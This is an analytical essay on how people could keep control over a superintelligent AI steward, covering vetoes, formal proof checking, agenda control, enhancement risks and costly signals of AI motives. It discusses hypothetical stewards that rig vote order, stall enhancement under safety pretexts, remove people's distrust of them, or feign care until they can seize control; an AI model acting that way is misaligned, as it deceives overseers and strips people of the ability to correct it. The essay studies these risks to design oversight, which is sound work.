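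A superintelligence would know far more than people about how to achieve things, and an aligned one would by definition have goals that are good for people. So some of Dahl's doubts apply more to human elites than to AI. But two of them also apply to AI: guardians may not act on what they know unless the people control them, and only the people can say who is fit to be a guardian. Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, criticized both arguments and concluded that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

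The philosopher David Estlund agreed that some people know better than others what a government should do, but in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he called it a fallacy to conclude that they should rule. "You might be correct," he wrote, "but what makes you boss?" In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), he considered whether economists should get extra votes. He thought that even if he trusted the economists, it would be wrong to expect everyone to accept their authority, because other reasonable citizens might not trust them.

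Mulligan replied that this standard would rule out democracy too, because reasonable people can object to any form of government. Estlund's defenders can answer that equal votes don't place anyone above anyone else, so democracy needs less justification than rule by the wise. A superintelligence's greater ability would be too obvious to deny, but people could accept that it was better at chemistry and still doubt that it was better at deciding what to use chemistry for.

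*Authority and Expertise* gives a different reason for caution. An expert's authority is meant to make up for the failings of the people who obey, so it is justified only if a policy of obeying the expert doesn't bring back very similar failings. People who can't tell a good plan for Mercury from a bad one may also be unable to tell a trustworthy AI from a persuasive fraud.

According to these arguments, people have a claim to authority, but they still need a way to exercise it. Dahl thought people could delegate decisions and still govern themselves, as long as they kept final control of the agenda and could take back what they delegated.

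### Ways to divide authority

The simplest way to divide the work is for people to choose the goals and the AI to find ways to achieve them. For example, a town council might ask for classrooms that stay dry, and an engineer would choose between a flood wall and a pump. This gets harder when the method affects other things people care about. The wall might flood the next town or cost as much as a hospital. For people to have a real part in steering, the AI must tell them about such effects and let them change their goals in response.

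People also have to know enough to ask for the right thing. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) writes that when outsiders pose a mathematical question, it is unlikely to be the one whose answer would help them most. He doesn't think mathematicians working alone would choose the right question either, which is why applied mathematics often needs people with different expertise to work closely together. Choosing goals for a superintelligence would probably take similar collaboration, not just a list of wishes.

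Another arrangement lets people veto the AI's plans. Matthew Adelstein, who writes about ethics under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that this would make decisions worse, just as a beginner with a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves would make him play worse. The comparison works if the AI wants what people want and is nearly always right. But even then, a veto could be worth having if the AI's rare mistakes are terrible.

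Suppose 1 percent of the AI's plans are bad. A human panel stops 60 percent of the bad plans, but also wrongly stops 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it prevents six disasters and loses about 50 benefits. In general, the veto is worth having if

$$p\,c\,H > (1-p)\,f\,B$$

where *p* is the share of plans that are bad, *c* is the share of bad plans the panel stops, *f* is the share of good plans it stops, *H* is the harm a bad plan does and *B* is the benefit of a good one. With these invented numbers, the veto pays if a bad plan does more than about eight times as much harm as a good plan does good. If the panel understood nothing and stopped 5 percent of plans at random, the harm would have to be 99 times as great. So people might sensibly keep a veto over dismantling planets and give up their veto over train timetables. They would also need enough time to use it, and doing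 nothing in the meantime would have to be safe. In an emergency, a veto might be worse than useless.

People could also reserve certain decisions for themselves. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a goal like this, where AIs deal with the risks from powerful AI while humans keep control of longer-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern Earth. This works only if the AI's technical decisions don't settle the reserved ones first. Suppose the safest defense system is one that only the AI can operate, so the AI builds it. People could still choose any government they liked, but that government would be subject to a system it couldn't operate. Somebody other than the AI must therefore decide which questions are only technical. People could take on more of these decisions as they learned more, much as they would come to settle more by voting under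 CEV.

Finally, each person could have a loyal AI adviser. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest developing AI delegates that would faithfully argue for people's interests and could keep up with other AIs. Rosa's adviser might read the whole plan for Mercury and warn her that it would make her sister's home uninhabitable.

A defendant who knows no law relies on her lawyer in a similar way, but a lawyer who betrays a client can lose his license. Rosa's adviser would have to work for her, not the company that made it. It would also need to be clever enough to find faults in the steward's plans and different enough not to share its blind spots. Rosa couldn't follow all its reasoning, but she could compare advisers from several makers and track whose warnings came true. Sparrow would no doubt point out that a steward with no rival could switch all of them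 off.

### What mathematicians can check

In 2026, mathematicians began to rely on AI for proofs they couldn't have found themselves. They can do this because computers can check the proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean for this. An earlier formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, took about 20 years of human labor. In September, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, and a person reading one line a second without sleep would need about five months to finish it.

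Nobody has to read every step of the proof. Each step either follows the rules or doesn't, so a program can check it without any insight, even if the proof's author is dishonest.

Someone still has to check that the theorem is the right one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and it rules out any solution to

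$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard's code accidentally allows zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the code as a meaningful statement, although it would reject any attempt to prove it.

Such mistakes can be much harder to spot. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions needed to understand what it proves take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones carefully. That month, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

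Accepting a result because Lean has verified it also requires trust. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes such results but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because he hasn't convinced himself that they are true. This appeal is much safer than most, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun the check.

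People could check the Mercury plan's orbital calculations this way, and perhaps prove that the software controlling the machines met its specification. They couldn't check the whole plan, because nobody knows how to write "this plan is good for people" in Lean. They would have to use a substitute, such as "nobody goes hungry and everybody lives to 200", which might leave out something important. When Buzzard's code left out a condition, the result was false, so no proof of it could pass. But a badly chosen aim may still be achievable, as it was for Williamson's humanoids, who did guard men from harm.

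Long-term consequences are also hard to check. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a model of the solar system, but not that the model includes everything that matters. The council will find out whether its wall works the next time the river rises, but the plan for Mercury might not go wrong for 300 years, and by then people could no longer put the planet back.

### Answers without understanding

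Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected in September to how AI companies were using their subject. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study and simplify until students could learn them. AI can now produce the solution without the rest of the process. The medalists suggested that all of humanity might face a similar problem.

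*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes logical proofs, which make a result certain, from intelligible proofs, which let people see why it is true and use the ideas elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first grasping the main ideas. OpenAI's AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, came with a proof in Lean, but De Toffoli and Duede thought it wasn't yet clear how much understanding mathematicians would get from it.

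*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum between mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand and those who try to understand in order to solve problems. Gowers didn't want to tell either group that its attitude was wrong. As a boy he failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the attempt helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

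People may differ about government in the same way. Some citizens only want a good decision about Mercury and would happily take it from a steward. Others want people to make the decision, and would lose something even if the steward's answer were perfect. But even citizens who only want good answers have a reason to care about understanding, because somebody has to decide which questions to ask next. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) calls OpenAI's October papers a watershed. But he says that even solving every problem in a major research program wouldn't have "solved number theory", any more than the periodic table solved chemistry.

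### Institutions that no longer need people

The town's engineer listens to the council partly because it pays her. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of people's influence over large institutions similarly depends on what people provide. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national income has long gone to pay for labor. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they might refuse to shoot.

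If AI did all this work, governments would lose those reasons without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Sharing out the AI's wealth might not help, because people would then get their income from a government that no longer depended on them.

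Norway is an encouraging exception. It remained a democracy after striking oil in 1969, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong. Pensioners also keep their rights even though no one needs their work, but they have votes and children who expect to grow old. These examples suggest that people should secure their authority while institutions still depend on them. But Norway's police, judges and tax collectors are still human, so its example doesn't show what would happen if AI replaced them.

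*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. People who saw that they were losing their jobs and influence might interrupt it, for instance by voting for limits on AI while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, since companies and countries that held back on AI would lose ground to those that didn't.

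A caring steward could respect people's votes without needing anything from them. But even if it obeyed every vote, it could get its own way by deciding what people voted on. Suppose three voters disagree about how to use the material from Mercury:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Power stations | Homes | A telescope |
| Ben | Homes | A telescope | Power stations |
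| Carla | A telescope | Power stations | Homes |

Two out of three people prefer power stations to homes, two prefer homes to a telescope, and two prefer a telescope to power stations. If the steward wants power stations, it can hold the first vote between homes and a telescope. Homes win, then lose to power stations. If it wants a telescope, it can start with power stations against homes. Power stations win, then lose to the telescope. By choosing the order of the votes, the steward can get whichever result it likes without breaking a promise or miscounting a vote.

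The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Opinions don't always divide this way, but a steward could also leave out an option, or describe one as "safe" and another as "untested". This is why Dahl thought people had to control the agenda as well as the vote. They would need to be able to propose their own options, ask different AIs to draft them, and choose the order of voting.

### Improving together or handing over

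In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue against building AI that improves itself without human help. They would rather have developers train and test AI for its skill at doing research with people, including choosing problems, designing experiments and working on safety. Both the AI and the humans would get better, which they hope will lead to "co-superintelligence", where humans have greatly augmented abilities and are still a necessary part of all kinds of decision-making.

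Weston and Foerster argue for starting now because humans and AI are good at different things, so together they should make faster and safer progress than AI could alone. But Weston and Foerster also expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways, and they think successful co-improvement would end in an AI that can improve itself. At that point, the work might no longer need humans, and only a rule would keep them involved. Competitors who dropped the rule would move faster. People also might not improve much, since the homework experiments showed that working well with an AI doesn't guarantee learning from it.

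Bentham's Bulldog would eventually let AI make most of the important decisions. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, reason better, and decide quickly enough to keep up with technological change. He would first want strong evidence that they were aligned, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. He would also want them to have succeeded at smaller jobs, such as running a company. After that, he thinks they should reflect on what is right and do it, even if people disagree. He points out that nearly every past society did terrible things it thought were acceptable, and he expects people now are making similar mistakes, perhaps in how they treat animals.

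Bentham's Bulldog responds to the charge that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that the future may contain vastly more digital minds than humans, and that keeping humans in power would disenfranchise the digital minds. Estlund's question about what makes someone boss seems to apply to humans who rule over other minds. But it is a better reason to share power with those minds than to give it to whichever of them reason best. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that democracy has much value apart from the quality of its decisions, but many of his opponents believe it does.

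He suggests a compromise in which people would control the solar system, including Mercury, and AI would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people might be satisfied with that, since few have plans that extend beyond the solar system. But they would depend on the AI to keep the agreement long after it had become much more powerful than they were.

Verification is the weakest part of his plan. His follow-up essay for Forethought, *Can AI do philosophy?*, puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. But people can't check moral answers the way Lean checks proofs, and philosophers who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which AI is good at it. A reader commenting on Forethought's site also warned that whoever could rewrite the AIs' minds would control every institution at once.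 Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by companies or states presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't meet his conditions. The reader replied that a company could make its AIs virtuous, wait until people handed over power, and then change them.

He does want the handover to be reversible if it happens early, through a legal process that would let people take back control. He also says it isn't obvious that starting with humans in charge is less risky, because humans have locked in harmful institutions too. That's true, but people who keep control can still hand it over later. Once they have handed it over, they can get it back only if the AI obeys the law or they have kept enough power to enforce it. So there is a good case for taking AI's moral advice much more seriously than people now take philosophers' advice, but a weaker one for giving up the ability to reject it.

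### How much people would have to understand

Dahl thought a democracy should give every citizen an adequate and equal opportunity to find out which choice would best serve her interests. To judge this for Mercury, Rosa would need to be able to explain to a neighbor what each option would do to the things they cared about, what might go wrong, and which effects nobody could undo. She wouldn't need to know how to take a planet apart, but she would need to know enough to suggest an option the steward had left out and to recognize early signs that a plan was failing.

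Not everyone would have to study every decision. Only a small minority of mathematicians can read Lean well enough to check a difficult definition, and the others rely on them. Citizens could similarly choose a panel by lottery, give its members a year with tutors and rival AI advisers, and let them question the steward in public. Other citizens would have reason to trust the panel if its members had no stake in the answer and anyone could examine the same evidence. But if only a few people were capable of serving, they could become guardians themselves.

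An independent group could test whether a panel understood enough by hiding serious flaws in some plans, leaving others alone, and seeing which ones the panel stopped. This would give estimates of *c* and *f* in the formula for a veto. The flaws would have to come from an AI about as clever as the steward, because people are likely to be better at finding the kinds of mistakes that people would think of. If the panel stopped good plans as often as bad ones, its veto would be no better than chance, and its members would need better teaching or simpler plans.

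## Safety reasons for an aligned AI to slow or withhold enhancement

A citizens' panel would probably catch more flaws in a steward's plans if its members had better memories and could follow longer arguments. The steward could agree and still tell them to wait, because enhanced people might kill a great many others, leave everyone else far behind, go mad, or break the systems that keep them safe. These dangers are real, but a steward could also cite them because it liked being in charge.

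### More people who could do terrible harm

In 2008, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that making people cleverer without also making them morally better would be dangerous. They thought great harm is easier to do than great good, and that science keeps making great harm easier, for instance by helping people engineer viruses. Cognitive enhancement would speed science up. Among billions of people, a few will be wicked enough to use the resulting weapons, and nobody yet knows how to improve people's morals enough to prevent this.

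Suppose one person in a million would kill everyone if they could, and one in ten thousand is clever enough to design a virus that would do it. If the two traits are unrelated, a population of eight billion will contain, on average, fewer than one person with both. If enhancement makes everyone clever enough, it will contain about 8,000.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, denied that it is easier to harm people than to help them. He pointed out that in 2009 an airline passenger had stopped a bomber and probably saved all 290 people on board, and that vaccination had eradicated smallpox. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, whereas most drivers will never get a chance to save that many. They compared a life to a house of cards, which collapses if someone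 removes one card. They seem to be right that harm is easier.

Harris's better argument was that while people wait for a moral treatment that may never arrive, they go on dying of diseases that cleverer scientists might have cured. He also cited the astronomer Martin Rees's warning about "global village idiots", who might cause a disaster by accident. Greater intelligence might prevent that, but kindness wouldn't. Persson and Savulescu answered that they had never wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and asked why people couldn't pursue it alongside moral enhancement. Under a steward, fewer people would probably die because of delay, since the steward could cure the diseases itself. Delay would mainly deprive people of growth, and perhaps of their chance to become independent.

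Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Luckily, nuclear bombs need rare materials. They might have been a black ball if anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from acting, countries can't reliably cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

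If it is, making most people kinder would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose there are 8,000 of them, and the number needed is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. Halving the group then reduces the chance that it is large enough by

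$$1 - \frac{\log 4000}{\log 8000} \approx 0.077$$

or about 8 percent. Even a treatment that cured 99 percent of the group would only about halve the risk.

But a steward with no rival would already have ended the semi-anarchic condition. It could control weapons instead of intelligence. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need the machines that make it. Rosa could then improve her memory without being able to make a virus at home.

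Some controls would be much more intrusive. In Bostrom's most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI watches for suspicious behavior. He calculated that this system would take less than 1 percent of the world's income if it cost $140 per person a year. The surveillance would work only while the steward could outthink the people it was watching. As people became nearly as capable as the steward, they would have to be able to stop one another.

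Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defended an imaginary "God Machine" that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. They argued that it would leave people with extensive freedom and that protecting victims justifies the freedom lost. Sparrow replied in *Better living through chemistry* that people could be unfree even under a machine that intervened only against immoral choices. Harris objected in *Moral Blindness* that being good means choosing, for a reason, not to do wrong. The machine might still restrict people less than a ban on enhancement would, since they could become as intelligent as they liked. But an AI steward that could detect murder plans by reading everyone's mind could also detect plans to vote against it.

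### People who would race ahead

Yudkowsky wanted people to grow at a speed they could absorb and to remain the main characters in their own story. In the comments on *Amputation of Destiny*, a reader called Zubon objected that this speed would vary from person to person. Among six billion people, someone's would be "really really fast", and that person might soon overshadow everyone else as thoroughly as a Mind would.

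Suppose everyone starts with equal ability, and most people double theirs every fifty years, but Ines doubles hers every five. After fifty years, she is 512 times as able as they are. People who would rather grow slowly may hurry to keep up with her, even if they would all be happier if nobody hurried.

Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence with no rival could isolate people who grew too fast, or slow down their subjective time. If Ines were an upload running at a tenth of normal speed, she would still feel herself double her ability every five years, but each doubling would take fifty years for everyone else. Her mother would age ten years for each of hers. A later commenter warned that different speeds would split society into groups that could hardly deal with one another.

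Zubon thought it odd to limit one person's intelligence because other people weren't ready for it. It would be odd if the only harm were envy, since nobody should stop a girl from learning the violin because her sister hates coming second. But if an enhanced person could use her greater intelligence to take over everyone's food supply, others would object to her control as they would to anyone else's. An aligned AI would have good reason to limit her power, and would have good reason to limit her intelligence only if it couldn't otherwise stop her from using it to gain that power.

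| Rule | How it would work | What it would cost in liberty |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pacing | Everyone who wants to grow does so at the same rate | Fast growers have to wait, and slow ones have to hurry or drop out |
| A cap | Nobody may get more than a certain distance ahead | The few people who want to go furthest can't |
| Staged access | Small groups go first and others follow if all goes well | Later groups have to wait, and someone decides who goes first |

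A cap would interfere with the fewest people, but it would have to allow for those who don't want to grow. If nobody could be more than ten times as able as the least able person, anyone who refused enhancement would hold everyone else back. It would be fairer to set the cap relative to the middle of the group who want to grow, and to raise it as they improve. Another commenter noted a further drawback of equal pacing: it might leave people unable to stand out except by luck.

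Gordon and Ragonese (2022), in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, proposed a form of staged access. They argued that Persson and Savulescu's position leads to a "spinning wheel of delays", because cognitive enhancement has to wait for moral enhancement, but scientists may need cognitive enhancement to invent moral enhancement. They would therefore give cognitive enhancement first to the scientists who work on moral enhancement. Once a safe moral treatment existed, other people could have cognitive enhancement if they accepted the moral treatment too.

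A steward could do the research itself, so it wouldn't need to enhance scientists. The entry requirement would be more worrying if a steward imposed it, because the steward would decide what counted as moral. If it regarded distrust of stewards as a vice, it could remove that distrust from everyone before they became clever enough to challenge it.

### Damage to minds and values

In 2009, Yudkowsky warned that upgrading a human mind would be at least as hard as designing a new intelligent species. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now, so improving one part could disrupt the rest. His example was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which children are extremely sociable and often talk fluently, but lack the usual fear of strangers and struggle with arithmetic. One explanation is that the back of the brain is unusually small while the front is nearly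 normal, so signals from the front dominate. If so, enlarging the front of a healthy brain might cause similar problems.

Each upgrade would also take the brain further from anything evolution had tested. If each of twenty upgrades had a 2 percent chance of doing serious harm, the chance of getting through all of them safely would be

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

Yudkowsky suspected that later changes would be riskier than early ones, which would make the odds worse. Rosa could restore a backup if she or someone else noticed a problem. But some kinds of madness might take years to appear, and she might never notice if her goals shifted gradually.

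*Wisdom of Nature* (2008), by Bostrom and Sandberg, calls the brain "arguably the most complex thing in the known universe" and asks how anyone could realistically hope to improve it. Bostrom has suggested a useful test for a proposed enhancement: if the change is easy and has no drawbacks, why hasn't evolution already made it? Sometimes the answer is a drawback that no longer matters. Babies with bigger heads used to be more likely to die at birth and kill their mothers, but surgeons can now deliver them by Caesarean section. A brain that used more energy was a handicap when food was scarce. An aligned AI could start with changes like these.

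Yudkowsky's warning was mainly about people trying to enhance themselves without help. He thought a superintelligence could foresee what each change would do, adjust everything that depended on it, and find a gradual path that didn't drive anyone insane. So his argument gives an aligned AI a reason to test enhancements carefully, but also to provide them, since people tired of waiting might try something far more dangerous on their own.

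AI systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, and the computer scientist Wei Dai suspects that human values do too, even when people's brains are healthy. An aligned AI might give people power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, as happened to the decadent humanity Luck imagined. It might also, while trying to help, produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

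Other AIs might corrupt people's values on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have an advantage because an AI can easily measure whether it has changed someone's mind, but the difference between manipulation and useful discussion is hard to define.

An aligned AI would presumably try to avoid corrupting the people it enhances, since they would want it to, but it would have to be able to tell corruption from growth. If a woman lost interest in her old friends after her tenth upgrade, the AI would have to work out whether she had outgrown them or lost part of her ability to love people.

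Dai's argument is a good reason to enhance people slowly and let them discuss each change with friends who haven't had it, but not a good reason to leave people as they are. Unenhanced people may be easier to manipulate, and a life of perfect comfort under a superintelligence is also very different from the conditions their values developed for. Isolating them from bad influences wouldn't solve this because, as Dai noted, people need contact with others to develop morally.

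### Breaking the protections too soon

A steward might protect people with spacecraft that deflect asteroids and laboratories that detect new viruses. Enhanced people could have good reasons to want to shut these defenses down, especially if the laboratories also monitored everyone's mail. But they might become able to break the defenses before they could run replacements, because an engineer would need to find only one weakness to disable a system that took thousands of discoveries to build.

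Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones so that, ideally, the protection arrives first, a principle he calls differential technological development. A steward could similarly teach people to run its defenses before teaching them anything that would help them break those defenses. For example, human crews might track asteroids for a year while the steward watched and stepped in only to prevent a collision. It would then hand over that system and start on the next one.

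People should be especially suspicious of this reason for delay, because the delay would protect the steward's power as well as their lives. Like a colonial government that neglected the schools, a steward could even create the problem itself by building defenses that only it could operate.

### Telling a delay from a refusal

A guardian can always cite safety as a reason to delay enhancement, because no change to a brain will ever be perfectly safe. One that demands certainty will therefore wait forever. Persson and Savulescu wanted enough moral enhancement to "ensure" that nobody would use weapons of mass destruction, and Harris answered that "There is no such thing as *ensuring* safety."

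An AI that weighs the harm of waiting against the risk of enhancement will stop delaying at some point. Suppose an implant has an 8 percent chance of damaging Rosa's brain, and each decade of research halves the risk. Rosa thinks losing a decade of enhanced life would be as bad as a 1.5 percent chance of damage. The first decade of waiting removes 4 percentage points of risk and the second removes 2, so she should wait for both. A third would remove only 1, so after twenty years she should accept the remaining 2 percent risk. It is her brain, so the choice should mostly be hers. The AI has a stronger case for overruling her if she might harm other people.

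A guardian that wants to stall can keep its reasons vague, set a condition that nobody can meet, hide the results, or change the condition once someone has met it. A justified delay should make each of these difficult:

1. The steward states its reasons and publishes its evidence, so that people can argue with it.
2. It names conditions that would end the delay and that someone could actually meet.
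3. Other people can check how much progress there has been.
4. The steward can't extend the delay whenever it likes.

Suppose the steward has designed a memory implant that its simulations suggest might cause a rare form of dementia within five years. It publishes the simulations and promises to offer the implant to everyone if 1,000 volunteers go five years without a case. This is a reasonable test because, if the true risk were 0.3 percent or higher, the chance of seeing no cases would be at most about 5 percent (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). The volunteers choose the doctors who examine them and keep the records. After six years, human-run clinics automatically receive the designs, unless an elected court grants an extension of up to two years.

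The delay would fail the test if the steward said only that humanity wasn't ready, or demanded proof that the implant would never hurt anyone. It would also fail if the steward examined the volunteers itself and then announced, in the fifth year, that it needed ten thousand more volunteers. The steward might have discovered a new danger, but it should have to convince the court. The judges would need AI advisers that the steward didn't control, because otherwise they would have to take its word.

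A steward could follow all these rules and still recruit only three volunteers a year, so the doctors would also need to check how hard it was trying. A steward with no rival could also ignore the court or take back the designs. The rules couldn't prevent that, but people could at least see that it had broken them.

### Enhancement that would itself be wrong

Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that if safe moral enhancements ever existed, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed* (2014) points out that if people are as bad as Persson and Savulescu suppose, their flaws will influence any program they design to fix those flaws. A superintelligence might avoid that problem, but it would be altering the values people use to judge whether it treats them well.

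Harris worried that moral enhancement would take away people's freedom to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu replied that a thoroughly decent person already can't bring herself to do some things, and that this doesn't make her less free. Their reply works for someone who asked to become more decent, but it doesn't justify changing someone overnight without her consent, even if she approves afterward, because the change may be what made her approve. If an AI steward has to stop a murderer, it can take away his weapons or lock him up instead of changing him, which leaves him able to object.

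Unequal enhancement is sometimes acceptable. A man who turns down an implant can't reasonably complain that his neighbor accepted one. But it would be wrong for an AI steward to offer implants only to people who praised it, or to let enhanced people gain unchecked power over everyone else. For example, if the enhanced half of a town could vote to ration the other half's water, the town would need rules against that before anyone got an implant.

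## What an offer of enhancement would show about an AI's motives

An AI steward could offer everyone the same safe implant, attach no conditions, and still be acting in its own interest. Asking about its motives wouldn't help, because a self-serving AI, one that gives no weight to what is good for people, would also say that it cared about them, at least while it needed their trust. People would learn more from a costly signal, an act that reveals a motive because anyone without that motive would lose too much by imitating it.

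### Why the cost has to differ

The idea comes from economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are until after he has hired them. Some produce 1 unit of output and some produce 2, and he would like to pay them accordingly. In the example, education doesn't make anybody more productive, but the more productive applicants find it easier. Reaching level *y* costs them *y*/2 and the others *y*.

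The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants won't bother if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

$$1 < y^* < 2$$

If the employer sets the education level at 1.5, he can tell exactly how productive an applicant is from her education. If he sets it at 0.5, everyone studies, and if he sets it at 3, nobody does, so he learns nothing in either case.

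For an AI, the wage becomes whatever it gains by being trusted, such as more computers and fewer attempts to switch it off. An act tells caring and self-serving AIs apart if

$$\text{cost to a caring AI} < \text{gain from being trusted} < \text{cost to a self-serving AI}$$

So an act can be very expensive and still show nothing, if it is equally expensive for both.

Giving people power is promising because it should cost a self-serving AI more. Both kinds of AI lose the use of whatever they hand over, but a caring AI also gets something it wants, since people will mostly use their new power for their own good. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI's payoff as

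$$(1-\alpha)\,G + \alpha H$$

where *G* is how much it achieves of its own goal, *H* is how well people do, and α, between 0 and 1, is how much it cares about them. Suppose that handing over some power plants lowers *G* by 10 and raises *H* by 5. A self-serving AI, with α at 0, loses 10. An AI with α at 0.6 loses only 1, because 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1. If being trusted is worth 5 to each of them, only the second will hand over the plants.

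In Mohseni's model, an AI with a goal it can never fully satisfy loses more by sharing power as it becomes more capable. Once it could use the same power plants to achieve 100 instead of 10, the AI with α at 0.6 would lose 37 by handing them over. Only an AI with α above about 0.95 would still gain. An AI that cares about people quite a lot might therefore still refuse to share power.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests a similar signal for AI in general. When a person overrules an AI, a badly aligned one loses more than a well-aligned one, which would have done nearly what the person wanted anyway. An AI's willingness to ask for human input might therefore show how well aligned it is. But the paper also notes that a badly aligned AI could ask often and still give up very little, if it asked only about decisions where it agreed with people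 or didn't much mind losing. A steward could likewise let people run the parks and the school timetables while it kept control of the defenses.

Spence's employer can also correct his beliefs about what a degree shows, because he hires many workers and finds out later how productive they were. People might be unable to correct their beliefs about what an offer of enhancement shows in this way, because they may only ever deal with one superintelligence.

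### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a government can show that it means what it says. It can sink costs, for instance by paying to mobilize its troops, or tie its hands, for instance by making a public promise that voters will punish it for breaking. A government bears a sunk cost whatever it does next, but when it ties its hands, it loses something only if it backs out. An AI would sink a cost by spending a year's computing power on designing implants. It would tie its hands by letting people guard the computers it runs on, so that they could shut it down if it stopped helping them.

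Sunk costs probably wouldn't show much about an AI's motives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that an aggressive United States would gain more by seeming restrained than a restrained one would, because nobody would attack it before it was strong enough to dominate everyone, so it would match any sunk cost that a restrained government was willing to pay. A self-serving AI would be in the same position. If trust is worth 10 to a caring AI but 1,000 to a self-serving one that plans to seize control later, no amount of spending will distinguish them, because the caring AI will give up first.

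Tying hands changes what the AI would gain by breaking its word, so it could work better, but the penalty must still deter the AI as it gets stronger. Fearon's earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explains why promises fail when power shifts. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to reduce the risk of attack by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans. But everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be tempted to push harder, so the promise wasn't worth making. Each side could know exactly what the other wanted and still be unable to rely on a deal. Powell (2006) traced several kinds of failed bargain to large, rapid shifts in power, and a superintelligence could gain power much faster than an army can.

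An AI that promises today to enhance people in twenty years, when they will no longer be able to switch it off, is in Russia's position. A caring AI would keep the promise because it wanted to, but a self-serving AI would make the same promise, so the promise is only weak evidence that an AI cares.

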